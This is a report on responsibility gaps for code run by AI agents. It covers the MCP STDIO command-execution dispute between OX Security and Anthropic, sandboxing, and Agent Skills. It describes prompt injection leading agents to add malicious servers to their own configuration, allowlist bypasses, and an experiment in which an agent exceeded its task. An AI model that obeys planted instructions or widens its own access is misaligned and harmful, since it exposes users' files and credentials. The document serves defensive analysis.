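# Who owns the risk when AI agents run code: responsibility gaps between protocols, registries and runtimes

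## How an agent comes to run code, and what it means to own the risk

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and other programs carry it out. The model only produces text, so the agent has to start a program to read a file, query a database or send a message. Third parties wrote many of these programs, such as tool servers, scripts bundled with instructions and plugins from an online listing. *Agent-invoked code* means any program that starts because an agent, or the software around it, called or loaded it. *Execution risk* is the chance that such code harms the machine, data or accounts it can reach.

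Ordinary software carries this risk too, but a person who opens an installer chooses one program at one moment. An agent may choose a tool, fill in its inputs and run it dozens of times in an afternoon, based on text it read a minute earlier. Several organisations supply the components involved, and any of them could limit what the code does but can reasonably assume that another already has.

Suppose a user wants an agent to turn a folder of old word-processor files into PDFs, and installs a converter written by a stranger. The converter does nothing except convert the files.

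### From the model's request to a running process

The user types the request into an application that contains the model. Developers call this application the *host*, or the runtime; Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is one example. The host gives the model the request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model answers with the name of the converter and the path of a file. Nothing has run yet; the host reads the answer and decides whether to act on it, perhaps after asking the user.

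A protocol usually carries the call from there. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, has become the de facto choice, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency. In MCP, the host creates one client, a connecting component, for each *MCP server*, a program that offers tools. The client requests the server's list of tools, forwards the model's choice and returns the result. The server does not receive the whole conversation. MCP's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. Developers usually build on an *SDK*, the protocol's official code library for their programming language, rather than write the message handling from scratch.

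An MCP server may run on a remote machine maintained by its operator or on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol maintainers specify that, in the *STDIO transport*, the client launches the server as a subprocess, exchanges text with it and can shut it down. A public dispute over command execution centres on this launch. The operating system creates the process, and the server then runs like any other program.

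An agent can also run code from a *skill*, a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that it loads when a task calls for it. If the converter came as a skill, the model would read the instructions and propose a shell command, and the host would run the script without a server. Other code runs without any request from the model, so a check on the model's requests would miss it. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin can include MCP servers, which run alongside every session, and hooks, which are commands that run at set events, such as after each edit.

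### How the code reached the machine

The converter first had to get from its author to the user's disk. The author uploads it to a package registry such as npm or PyPI, which stores the code and serves it to anyone who requests it by name. More broadly, a *registry* is any catalogue of tools, whether or not it holds the tools themselves. A *marketplace* is a listing from which users install plugins or skills, with or without review. Anthropic describes a Claude Code marketplace as "a catalog, not a hosted store", meaning that it lists plugins and where to fetch each one. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that installs the agent and connects it to real systems. In this example, the deployer is the user, who adds an entry for the converter to the host's settings.

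At this point, the user is mostly approving a name. The sample entry in Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* specifies the latest version of a package, so a new release can reach the machine without anybody editing the settings. The NSA warns that a server can change what it does after the user approves it, often without a new prompt. It also describes hosts that automatically look up tool names in public registries or local modules, which lets attackers load their own code by giving it the same name as another tool.

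### Why the code runs as the user, and what a sandbox changes

On a desktop operating system, a new process normally inherits the account of the process that started it. The user started the host, which started the converter, so the converter can open the user's tax records as easily as the folder of old documents. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you." Accounts keep people out of each other's files but do little to isolate programs run by the same person. The arrangement is also convenient, because nobody knows in advance which folder the user will want to convert next, and a tool with broad access works the first time.

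Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls these inherited rights "ambient authority", including stored credentials and network access. Goel describes an agent as a model, its tools, the environment they run in and the privileges available there. Problems arise when those privileges exceed what the task needs and the tools extend them to code or text that nobody vetted. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it through four scenarios, ten times each without defences. The agent went beyond the task in 40% of runs where it had a shell but needed only file access, and in every run where secrets were stored in environment variables, the settings a process inherits from its parent. The results show that these failures can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often they happen in practice, because Goel designed the scenarios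 to produce them and newer models have replaced GPT-5.1.

A *sandbox* limits what code inherits. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as a controlled environment that lets software use only the system resources it is authorised to use. This differs from a permission prompt. Anthropic distinguishes permissions, which determine whether a call runs, from isolation, which limits what the call can reach while running. A sensible sandbox for the converter would let it read one folder, write to another and use no network. If a later release contained code that searched for passwords, the code would still run but would not find any.

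The operating system confines the code that an agent runs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a setup in which the user chooses which files and network domains shell commands may access, and the operating system enforces that choice on each command and its child processes. Somebody still has to turn the sandbox on and apply it to the right process. In the code editor VS Code, sandboxing an MCP server is optional, and Microsoft supports it only on macOS and Linux. A library can provide a little protection by itself. ExMCP, an MCP library for the Elixir language, by default passes a new server only a short list of environment variables plus those the developer names. That would keep other secrets in the host's environment from the converter, but it would not keep the tax records from it.

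Even a good sandbox leaves some harm possible. Code with network access can leak whatever it can read, and code that can write to a project can damage it, as Anthropic warns.

An outsider can also cause harm through an agent running harmless code. *Prompt injection* is text planted in content an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, traces the weakness to the technology itself, which does not inherently separate data from instructions. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with authority of its own that an outsider can steer into misusing that authority. One of the old documents might contain a sentence telling the agent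 to convert a different folder and send the results away. The converter would work perfectly, and confining it to one folder would block that particular request. But the agent would still have treated the sentence as an instruction, so, as Goel notes, sandboxing alone cannot prevent prompt injection.

*Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites researcher Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's version lets an agent have any two of these without human approval. Applying either rule requires knowing everything the agent is connected to, which the converter's author does not know.

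### Three meanings of "owning" the risk

People who say that a company "owns" the risk of a tool may mean that a text names the company as responsible, that the company runs a working safeguard, or that the company pays when things go wrong. Any one of these can be true without the others.

An *owner*, in the strict sense, is the party that a specification, policy or law names as having to apply a safeguard. Being named is the easiest condition to check. For local servers, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers write that a client with one-click installation MUST show the exact command and get the user's approval, and that it SHOULD run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges. In internet standards, MUST is an absolute requirement and SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason. In a draft overview of the July 2026 revision, the maintainers also write that hosts "must obtain explicit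 user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the formal meaning only to capitalised words. They add that MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Oddly, their rules for tools place the firm duties, such as validating inputs and applying access controls, on the server, which in the converter's case is the stranger's own program, while the client only SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

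*Enforcement* means a working software mechanism that applies a safeguard, as distinct from a text that calls for it. A team can agree to run Claude Code only inside a container and commit the container's configuration to its repository. Anthropic calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", because Claude Code can still start without the container. Written instructions to the model guide it, but they also "aren't an enforcement boundary", according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

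The party whose system is damaged bears the loss, at least at first. With a local server, that is the user. The Model Context Protocol maintainers warn that attackers or bugs can cause irrecoverable data loss on the user's machine. After an agent misbehaves, Microsoft advises users to stop it, inspect what it did, restore their files and revoke any exposed credentials. It also reminds them that stopping a request doesn't undo actions already taken. A contract or a court may later require someone else to pay for the damage.

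*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the responsibility that comes with a role from liability, causation and capacity. Being named in a specification resembles having responsibility through a role, and paying for the damage resembles liability.

A *responsibility gap* exists when no party owns a safeguard, or when a safeguard has an owner but isn't enforced. The definition leaves out who bears the losses, because somebody always does, whether or not a safeguard existed. Losses still help to explain why gaps last, since a party that could easily add a sandbox has little reason to do so if it never bears the losses from not having one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related point that blame becomes less effective at preventing harm as more of the people involved can legitimately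 escape it.

Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for harms caused by learning machines for which no human can fairly be blamed, a usage that began with Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004). This report uses the term more narrowly, for a particular safeguard that some identifiable party could have supplied for a particular piece of code but did not.

### The converter, layer by layer

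The table follows the converter through both paths, first the layers that run it and then the parties that delivered it.

| Layer | What it can see | What it could restrict | To whom it might leave the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The request, tool descriptions, results | Which tool and file it asks for | The host |
| Host | The conversation, the launch command, each call | Whether the converter starts; the sandbox around it | The user, through a prompt |
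| Client and SDK | The launch command and the messages | Environment variables it passes on | The host's developer |
| Converter (server or script) | Its inputs, and any file the user can open | Paths and file types it accepts | The host |
| Operating system | The process, its account, files and connections | Access to files and the network | Whoever sets its rules |
| Author | The source code | What the code tries to do | The deployer |
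| Package registry | The upload and the uploader's account | What it stores and serves | The catalogue or the deployer |
| Catalogue or marketplace | The listing, sometimes the code | What it lists | The package registry or the deployer |
| Deployer | The listing, the prompts, the code if published | Whether to install; folders and credentials | The marketplace's review, the host's defaults |

The author knows that the converter needs one folder and no network, but has no control over the user's machine. The operating system could enforce those limits, but it has no information about what a file converter needs. The host is best placed to turn the author's knowledge into limits that the operating system enforces, but it can instead leave the decision to the user, in a prompt that shows a package name and a button.

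Suppose the host's documentation recommends a sandbox, but the host ships with it switched off and the user never finds the setting. The user ends up with a folder of PDFs and no sign that a safeguard was missing. Nothing enforces the safeguard, and it has an owner only if the documentation names someone, such as the user, to turn it on. A published method sorts such gaps into types and records who is responsible for each control.

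## The dispute over command execution in the Model Context Protocol

On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, published research on how hosts start local MCP servers. OX described a critical flaw at the core of the protocol, while Anthropic had told OX that the behaviour was expected. The two companies agree about how the software behaves but disagree about who should stop an outsider from choosing which program the software starts.

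### How a line of configuration becomes a running program

STDIO stands for standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. To tell a host how to start a local server, the user or an installer writes an entry in a configuration file. The entry contains a program's name, its arguments (the options that follow the name), and sometimes environment variables and a working folder. The host passes these settings to the SDK, which starts the program. Cantina, a security firm, traced this path through the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. It found the same path in an adapter from LangChain, a company that makes a framework for building agents. The adapter takes the same settings and passes them down.

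Developers can write a server in any language and keep it anywhere on the disk, so the SDK has no list of approved programs. It also can't identify an MCP server from the command alone, so the client has to start the program and wait for a valid reply. If the program is something else, the client returns an error, but only after the program has run, as OX Security notes in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*.

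On a user's own laptop, running commands from the configuration file gives nobody new powers, because anyone who can edit that file can normally start programs there already. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because only the client can then access the server. A local server that communicates over HTTP needs extra protection, since other programs on the machine, and sometimes a malicious web page, may be able to reach it.

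The launch becomes dangerous when someone other than the machine's owner can influence the entry. Cantina describes three conditions: software that accepts launch settings, a way for untrusted text to reach them, and a client that runs the result with meaningful privileges. Suppose a company's website for building agents lets visitors add MCP servers. A visitor fills in the launch settings, and the program starts on the company's computer. The visitor can now do things that only the company's administrators should be able to do. OX contrasts this with the intended use, in which the developer writes a fixed command into the application. The SDK handles both cases the same way because it receives only the finished text, with no record of who supplied it.

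Coding agents give attackers another way to run commands. Many hosts keep their configuration in an ordinary file, and some let the agent edit it. A prompt injection in a web page can then lead the agent to add a server, which the host starts, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the machine.

The protocol's maintainers don't dispute any of this. They list a malicious startup command in a client's configuration among the attacks on local servers. Cantina also quotes the notes from their 31 March 2026 meeting: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

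### What OX Security found

The research began in November 2025. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let developers configure their own STDIO server. They later found the same pattern in many other products.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the cases by how outside text reached the launch command. Web interfaces make up the largest group. LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, gave any visitor a session without a login, which was enough to add a server. The interfaces of Letta AI and DocsGPT offered only remote connections, but the software behind them still accepted a STDIO entry.

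Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, was the most vulnerable of the coding tools. After reading an attacker's page, the agent could add a server to its own configuration, and the editor would start that server without asking the user. Other tools, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, required at least one click.

The developers of Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, had anticipated the risk. Both products used an allowlist, which let them start only certain named programs. OX got past both lists because some of the permitted programs can run other commands.

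OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a security blogger's account of OX's findings. Nine days later, Anthropic revised its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, VentureBeat reports in *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". OX reported the LangFlow problem on 11 January but did not receive a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. OX told Anthropic of its plans to publish and says Anthropic raised no objection.

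### Where the headline figures come from

The two largest figures in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are the ones in its title, and neither is a count of compromised machines.

The 150 million downloads are a cumulative total for several packages. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for building MCP software, which add up to 152 million. Reinstallations and automated builds inflate any download count. A developer who installs a package that depends on the official SDK may also download the SDK, so one installation can count twice. The total also includes downloads by developers who wrote a fixed command into their application and never exposed it to anyone.

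The figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate. OX found 7,374 servers on public addresses through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and extrapolated from there. The estimate is about 27 times that number, and VentureBeat mentions a ratio without explaining it. Accounts also differ on what OX found. VentureBeat describes about 7,000 public servers with STDIO active, whereas flyingpenguin describes 7,374 that OX confirmed as vulnerable. A server can have STDIO active without letting a stranger choose the command. OX wrote "up to 200,000" in its announcement but "200K+" in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, its summary for security leaders, so the same figure is a maximum in one and a minimum in the other.

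OX reports making more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers. SecurityWeek describes these as "accepted", but OX's advisory lists 13 companies and projects that dismissed its findings as expected behaviour.

The research also led to at least ten CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that vendors patched more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with OX's announcement, which lists ten affected products and marks only three as patched, one as carrying a warning and six as reported. OX's advisory now has twelve numbered entries from its own research and lists five related ones that other researchers reported separately.

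The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, which shows that the problem reached production systems. How much an attacker could have done on each platform depends on what the service had isolated. Some vendors told OX that they already ran such code in a sandbox. OX accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data, but pointed out that an attacker could still use the computing power for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

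### Who said what in reply

Most public information about Anthropic's position comes from OX. According to VentureBeat, the only word Anthropic put on the record is "expected". Anthropic issued no separate statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment. OX also says the company considers STDIO's way of running commands a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input.

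flyingpenguin reproduces a longer reply, in which Anthropic calls the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design a secure default. This supports the first claim. It contains nothing about developers, so OX's paraphrase is the only basis for the second. The closest wording comes from LangChain, which told OX that checking untrusted input is "the responsibility of the application author". Anthropic may well hold the same view, but press accounts that put the sentence in its mouth go further than the quotation does.

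FastMCP's maintainers wrote, "We don't consider this a vulnerability," and pointed to the MCP specification, under which the transport starts a subprocess by design. According to flyingpenguin, Google treated the problem in Gemini CLI as a known issue with no fix planned soon, and Cursor called its behaviour intentional because the user has to accept the edit to the configuration file.

OX reports Microsoft's position but does not quote the company. Its advisory lists GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, among the products whose makers rejected the findings. The stated reason, which covers coding tools in general, is that the user had explicitly allowed the file to change. OX's summary for security leaders, however, credits Copilot with showing an explicit warning.

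FastMCP's maintainers had assigned responsibility to the specification, LangChain to the application and Cursor to the user. Each answer makes some sense on its own. LangChain's adapter, for example, can't distinguish a developer's fixed command from one that a visitor typed into a form. LangFlow could have distinguished them, since its own interface collected the text, but it passed the command on without an adequate check.

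### What the project's security policy covers

The protocol's maintainers explain in the Model Context Protocol security policy that a client and a local server might run with equivalent privileges, and that the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. They reason that anyone who runs a malicious server has let it execute code, and that a malicious client controls any process it started. They therefore treat a report that one can merely crash or stall the other as an ordinary bug. They also list intended behaviours that don't qualify as vulnerabilities. Injection flaws in the official SDKs and sandbox escapes do qualify.

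The maintainers also write, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." They say that deployments that run local servers with reduced privileges "are responsible for enforcing isolation at that boundary". Deployers are therefore responsible for a sandbox if they choose to use one, but they aren't required to use one. Sandboxing is only a SHOULD for clients, and the specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The client is thus nominally responsible for the safeguard, but nothing compels it to act.

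The policy's passage on STDIO covers two programs that might attack each other, but most of OX's cases involve a third party who supplies a command to an honest client. Calling those cases expected behaviour requires a further assumption, which VentureBeat states, that anyone who can write to the configuration already has the authority to run commands on that machine. This holds for a laptop's owner, but not for a visitor to a public website or a web page that steers somebody's coding agent. In the last two situations, the application broke the assumption and the SDK could not detect it.

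The protocol's consent rule does not help much here either. A client with one-click installation must show the command, identify it as potentially dangerous and let the user cancel. Cantina traces this duty to SEP-1024, a proposal that made it a formal requirement. The rule suits a user installing a file converter at home, but on a public website the person who clicks "approve" could be the attacker.

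The maintainers' rule covers one-click installations, and a vendor could argue that an agent's edit to a configuration file isn't one. OX found that users of some coding tools could approve such an edit without knowing what it contained. That approval would satisfy Cursor's condition even though the user hadn't seen the information that the maintainers require for an installation.

### Four proposed fixes and the case against them

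flyingpenguin lists four changes that OX proposed:

- The SDK would start servers only from a manifest, a file that declares what to run, instead of from a free-form command.
- An allowlist would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using launch settings that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities.

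Anthropic declined all four, according to the same account. OX's technical write-up describes a more modest request, for Anthropic either to have developers define a list of commands for users to choose from or just to add the "dangerous mode" flag.

Thousands of projects build on the SDK, so changing it would be less work than finding and fixing the same mistake in every application. OX argues that one change would protect them all instantly, but each project would still have to install the new version, and a stricter SDK could break working configurations.

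VentureBeat describes what it calls Anthropic's strongest technical counterargument. The transport's whole purpose is to start local programs, so a strict limit would either break it or move the danger into whatever program it starts. Dictating which programs developers could use would also make the standard less universal.

The allowlist is the weakest of the four proposals, and the best evidence against it is the Flowise case, which comes from OX's own work. flyingpenguin presents that case as proof that developers can't be left to filter commands themselves, but an allowlist in the SDK would face the same difficulty. Many legitimate servers rely on general-purpose launchers, which an attacker could use to run something else if the allowlist permitted them. Blocking the launchers would stop those servers from working.

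A list of complete commands, with every argument fixed, avoids this problem. Cantina recommends a version in which the user picks an approved server and the application looks up the command internally. But the application's developer has to write that list, because the SDK's maintainers can't know which servers a given product needs. Users also could no longer add a server of their choice, a feature that several of the affected products had offered.

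A "dangerous mode" flag would be less of a burden. It would make developers stop and think and give code reviewers something to search for, though it wouldn't block anything. But the SDK can't detect where a command came from, so developers would have to decide when to set the flag. Those who deliberately built a form for adding servers would probably have set it and carried on. In OX's example, the flag appears on a fixed, harmless command. If ordinary uses needed it too, developers would soon copy it from one project to the next without thinking.

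A manifest would mainly change where the command is written down. An attacker who could alter the manifest would have much the same power as one who can alter the configuration, unless somebody verified the manifest first. The first proposal therefore depends heavily on the signatures in the fourth, and on marketplaces being willing to check them. In OX's test, nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a malicious trial server.

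Abderrahmane Smimite used OX's advisory to audit the MCP server that ships with CISO Assistant, a security management tool. Smimite considers the finding narrower than its headline, because OX documented what happens when untrusted launch settings reach an MCP client, not a flaw in every MCP installation. The code supports this reading, since a command fixed in the developer's own source is safe from the attacks on web forms.

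Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that when the same failure appears across so many independent products, it stops being a developer's mistake and becomes a "distributed failure mode". Rees credited Anthropic with a meaningful step in revising its guidance, but added that "guidance is not an architectural control."

OX has the stronger evidence about how developers behave, but Anthropic argues more convincingly about what the SDK can detect. Only the application can tell whether its user is an administrator or a stranger, so the decisive check has to happen there. The SDK could still have a safer default. Calling the behavior "expected" addresses whether the software has a bug, but it doesn't explain why the SDK should give developers no warning when they connect a public form to a function that can run any program.

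### Patches and later changes

Vendors fixed many of the individual routes to command execution. The table combines OX Security's April 2026 list, its advisory and VentureBeat's 1 May review.

| Product | How outside text reached the launch | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Settings open to logged-in users | Fixed |
| Bisheng | Settings open to anyone who registered | Fixed |
| DocsGPT | STDIO option missing from the interface but still active | Fixed |
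| Letta AI | STDIO option missing from the interface but still active | Fixed on the company's own service |
| Flowise | Allowlist that OX bypassed | Fix released; VentureBeat advises against relying on the allowlist |
| Upsonic | Allowlist that OX bypassed | Warning added |
| LangFlow | Settings open to visitors without a login | Partly fixed |
| Windsurf | Agent edited its own configuration | No confirmed fix |
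| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Interface open without a login | No confirmed fix |

Cursor had dealt with a related problem before OX published. According to an advisory described by Cantina, Cursor stopped its agent from writing to sensitive MCP files without approval. This closed the route inside the host without changing the protocol, which is the kind of fix Anthropic's side of the dispute favors. VentureBeat points out that each patch covers only one product. A company that updates LiteLLM and later sets up a different STDIO tool gets the same default again.

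OX, like the maintainers, recommends running local servers in a sandbox. It also advises companies to keep sensitive AI services off the public internet and treat any launch settings that come from outside as hostile. OX has a commercial interest in the problem, as its announcement promotes new features in its products that detect unsafe STDIO configurations. flyingpenguin's author likewise recommends a gateway they built, and Cantina ends its analysis by offering its services.

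Anthropic no longer formally owned the protocol when OX first wrote to the company. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in December 2025. OX's announcement still describes MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic" and addresses its demands to the company. Under the current security policy, the SDK maintainers who receive a report check whether the other SDKs share the flaw, and they raise it with the specification's maintainers if the specification is the cause. This procedure would suit a problem present in every official SDK, but it applies to vulnerabilities, and the project regards the launch itself as intended behavior.

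As of 1 May, VentureBeat had found no architectural change in response to OX. On 28 July, the project released the largest revision of MCP since its launch. The main changes concern communication over a network. The protocol no longer keeps track of sessions and relies on OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online services. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) cites an analysis by the internet company Akamai, which found that the revision removes some older risks but leaves more responsibility with developers and platform operators. Kale (2026), who spent two years building agent systems on MCP, reaches a similar conclusion in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, writing that enforcement is shifting from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers.

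For local servers, the maintainers' current guidance still leaves sandboxing optional. Their Security Interest Group, which discusses threats to the protocol, refers the isolation of STDIO processes to the working group on transports. It leaves hardening guides for particular hosts to their makers, describing the guides as "documentation for those products rather than protocol work". In September, OX followed up with an analysis of more than 15,000 MCP servers and again found security shortcomings, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

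## Agent Skills: a file format that carries code without limits on it

The Model Context Protocol specification leaves sandboxing optional but recommends that the client provide it. Agent Skills, another common way to give an agent new abilities, doesn't assign that job to anyone. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open specification in December 2025, and agents from many other companies now read the same skill folders. The format has a standard place for executable code but no standard way to declare which files or websites that code needs.

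### What the folder contains and when its code runs

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with labelled fields, including a name and a description, followed by instructions in prose. Agent Skills' *Specification* lets skill authors write the instructions however they like and add a scripts folder for executable code, as well as other folders for reference documents and templates.

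Reading dozens of skills in full at the start of every conversation would waste much of the model's limited context, so hosts load each skill in stages. At startup, the model receives only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process). When a request matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions. It opens the skill's other files or runs its scripts only when the instructions call for them.

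Suppose a user installs the file converter from the earlier example as a skill on Monday and doesn't mention a document until Thursday. The converter's code first runs on Thursday, because the model judges that a request resembles the skill's short description. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, a post from a company that sells a security tool for coding agents, calls this "awkward security timing". The user thought about the skill's safety on Monday, if at all, and is thinking about the documents by Thursday. The files may also have changed in between. Anthropic notes that Claude Code picks up edits to skill folders during a running session.

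The model may never read the script either. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that Claude runs a script through the shell and receives only the output. This saves tokens and is more reliable than having the model write similar code each time. But the model then has no particular reason to open the script, where it might have noticed something odd.

Anthropic has extended the format in Claude Code so that an author can embed shell commands in the instruction file itself. When someone invokes the skill, Claude Code runs these commands and inserts their output into the instructions before the model sees anything. Administrators can turn this feature off.

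### What the specification covers about execution

Only two of the six fields in SKILL.md have much to do with running code. The first, compatibility, holds up to 500 characters of free text about what the skill needs, such as a programming language or internet access. The text is meant for whoever sets up the skill, and a host can't reliably turn it into a network rule. A skill can still use the internet even if the field is empty or doesn't list internet access.

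The Agent Skills maintainers define the second field, allowed-tools, as a list of "pre-approved tools the skill may use". They mark it as experimental and warn that support may vary between agents. In Claude Code, the field only removes permission prompts for the listed tools. Despite its name, it "does not restrict which tools are available", according to Anthropic, and a user who wants to block a tool must add a rule to the host's own settings.

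GitHub treats the field similarly, and Copilot asks for permission before using an unlisted tool. GitHub warns authors and users not to pre-approve the shell unless they have reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trust the source. Otherwise, a malicious skill or a prompt injection could run commands without anyone confirming them.

The skill's author fills in this list, so a stranger can propose which permission prompts the host should skip. Anthropic acknowledges that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". For skills that arrive inside a project, Claude Code ignores the list until the user accepts the project folder as trusted. This check is sensible, but it requires the user to judge the whole folder at once.

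A skill can also run code that isn't in its folder, because its instructions can tell the agent to run a command that downloads a package from a registry and starts it immediately. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills* advises skill authors to pin versions, or specify the release they want, so that the command keeps working the same way. Pinning an exact version also prevents the command from downloading a later release that has been compromised. But six of the guide's own sample commands specify only a major version, which allows newer releases within that version, and its sample Python script lists a package with no version.

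The guide describes several of these download tools as using "isolated environments". The isolation stops one program's packages from conflicting with another's, but doesn't limit which of the user's files a program can open. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, requires explicit flags before a program can use files or the network. A careful author could use it to ship a script with restrictions, but because the author chooses the flags, this gives the user little protection from an author they don't trust.

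Scripts can't prompt the user for permission, because agents run them in shells where nobody can respond. For destructive operations, the maintainers suggest that authors consider requiring a confirmation flag. The flag may prevent a careless mistake, but the agent supplies it, so a person sees the decision only if the host prompts them for approval.

### Naming a tool and limiting what it can touch

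The specification's example of allowed-tools lists a file-reading tool and shell commands that begin with git, the version control program. As grith points out, these entries don't specify which files the agent may read, or which repository or credentials it may use with git.

If the converter is a Python script, the host needs permission to start Python. That permission doesn't restrict the script to the folder of old documents, so without a sandbox the script can also open the user's tax records.

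A useful limit would name what the script may access and would also apply to any program the script starts. grith sketches such a declaration, which lists files, programs, network addresses and secrets. The skill's author would request access, the host or its operator would decide how much to grant, and the host would deny anything undeclared. The current specification gives authors no way to write such a request in a form that every host can read.

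### What the maintainers tell people who build hosts

Agent Skills' guide for developers, *How to add skills support to your agent*, discusses trust but does not ask hosts to confine scripts. A skill may come with a project that the user has just downloaded, so the guide suggests that hosts consider loading such skills only if the user has marked the project as trusted. It also recommends hiding any skill that a permission system blocks, and notes that a dedicated tool for opening skills gives the host a place to enforce permissions or ask for consent.

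These passages weaken the claim that the maintainers left safety out altogether. The maintainers expect some hosts to have permission systems, and a host that requires approval for every shell command would also require it before running a skill's script.

But the guide's advice is mostly about whether a skill may load. It mentions sandboxes only as places where a host may have trouble finding the user's skills, and it doesn't recommend running scripts in one. It does recommend letting the model read everything in a skill's folder without asking the user for permission, to avoid a stream of dialogs. This covers only reading, so a host can still ask before it runs a script.

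The guide's rule for skills with the same name could even increase the risk. Under this rule, which the maintainers call a universal convention, a project's skill replaces the user's own. A project that the user has trusted could therefore replace their familiar converter with a different one, and the only sign might be a warning in a log. Anthropic documents the opposite order for Claude Code, where the user's personal skill takes priority, so the user's own converter would run.

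### Two hosts, two script runners

The format doesn't limit execution, so whoever builds the part of the host that starts the scripts has to supply any limits. Microsoft and Cloudflare both call this part a script runner, but they divide the work differently.

Microsoft's Agent Framework is a library for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, the framework finds skills, shows their descriptions to the model and gives the model a tool for requesting that a script be run. The developer supplies the runner that executes it. The Python version raises an error if a skill folder contains scripts and the developer hasn't supplied a runner, so the scripts can't run by accident.

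Microsoft provides a sample runner that starts the script as an ordinary process on the same machine. Microsoft labels the sample "for demonstration purposes only" and suggests that developers consider adding a sandbox, resource limits, input checks and logs before production use. In the C# version, passing one extra argument enables the runner. Building a sandbox could be a project in itself, so a developer in a hurry may well leave the demonstration runner in place.

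In *What's New in Agent Skills* (2026), a blog post from March, Microsoft tells developers, "You control the execution environment". This makes the developer the owner of the sandbox, though the phrase "consider adding" is a soft way to assign that responsibility. Enforcement begins only when the developer builds it.

Microsoft also advises developers to limit each skill to the access it requires. The skill's author knows what access that is, but the format has no field for stating it precisely, so each developer has to work it out from the code.

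Human approval could catch some problems, but Microsoft describes it in two different ways. According to the blog post, every skill tool, including the one that runs scripts, requires approval by default. In the documentation, approval for scripts is an option that the developer turns on. The pages may describe different versions, since their code samples use different names for the same components. Developers would need to check how their version behaves, because relying on the wrong page could lead them to release an agent that runs scripts without approval.

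Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, takes on more of the job. Its *Agents SDK v0.14.0* (2026), a release note from June, announced skills that an agent can load from the application or from R2, the company's storage service, which lets a team keep its skills outside the application. Loading a skill from R2 doesn't let the agent run its scripts. The developer has to add a runner separately, and without one the model never receives the tool for running scripts.

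Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* documents what this runner allows. If the developer connects the agent's workspace, scripts can read it but can't change it by default. They have no network access and can't call the agent's other tools unless the developer permits it. They stop after 30 seconds by default, and any files they produce go back to the model. With these defaults, the converter could read the old documents and return PDFs, but it couldn't send the documents to a stranger over the network.

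Cloudflare leaves the developer to decide whether to run scripts and which restrictions to relax. The developer also has to control who can put skills in the bucket, since the documentation describes no check on their contents. The settings apply to the runner, not to individual skills, so enabling network access for one skill would apparently enable it for every skill on that runner. Cloudflare calls the whole feature experimental and script execution "early", but its runner shows that a host can read the standard format and still impose firm limits.

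### Should a portable format include limits?

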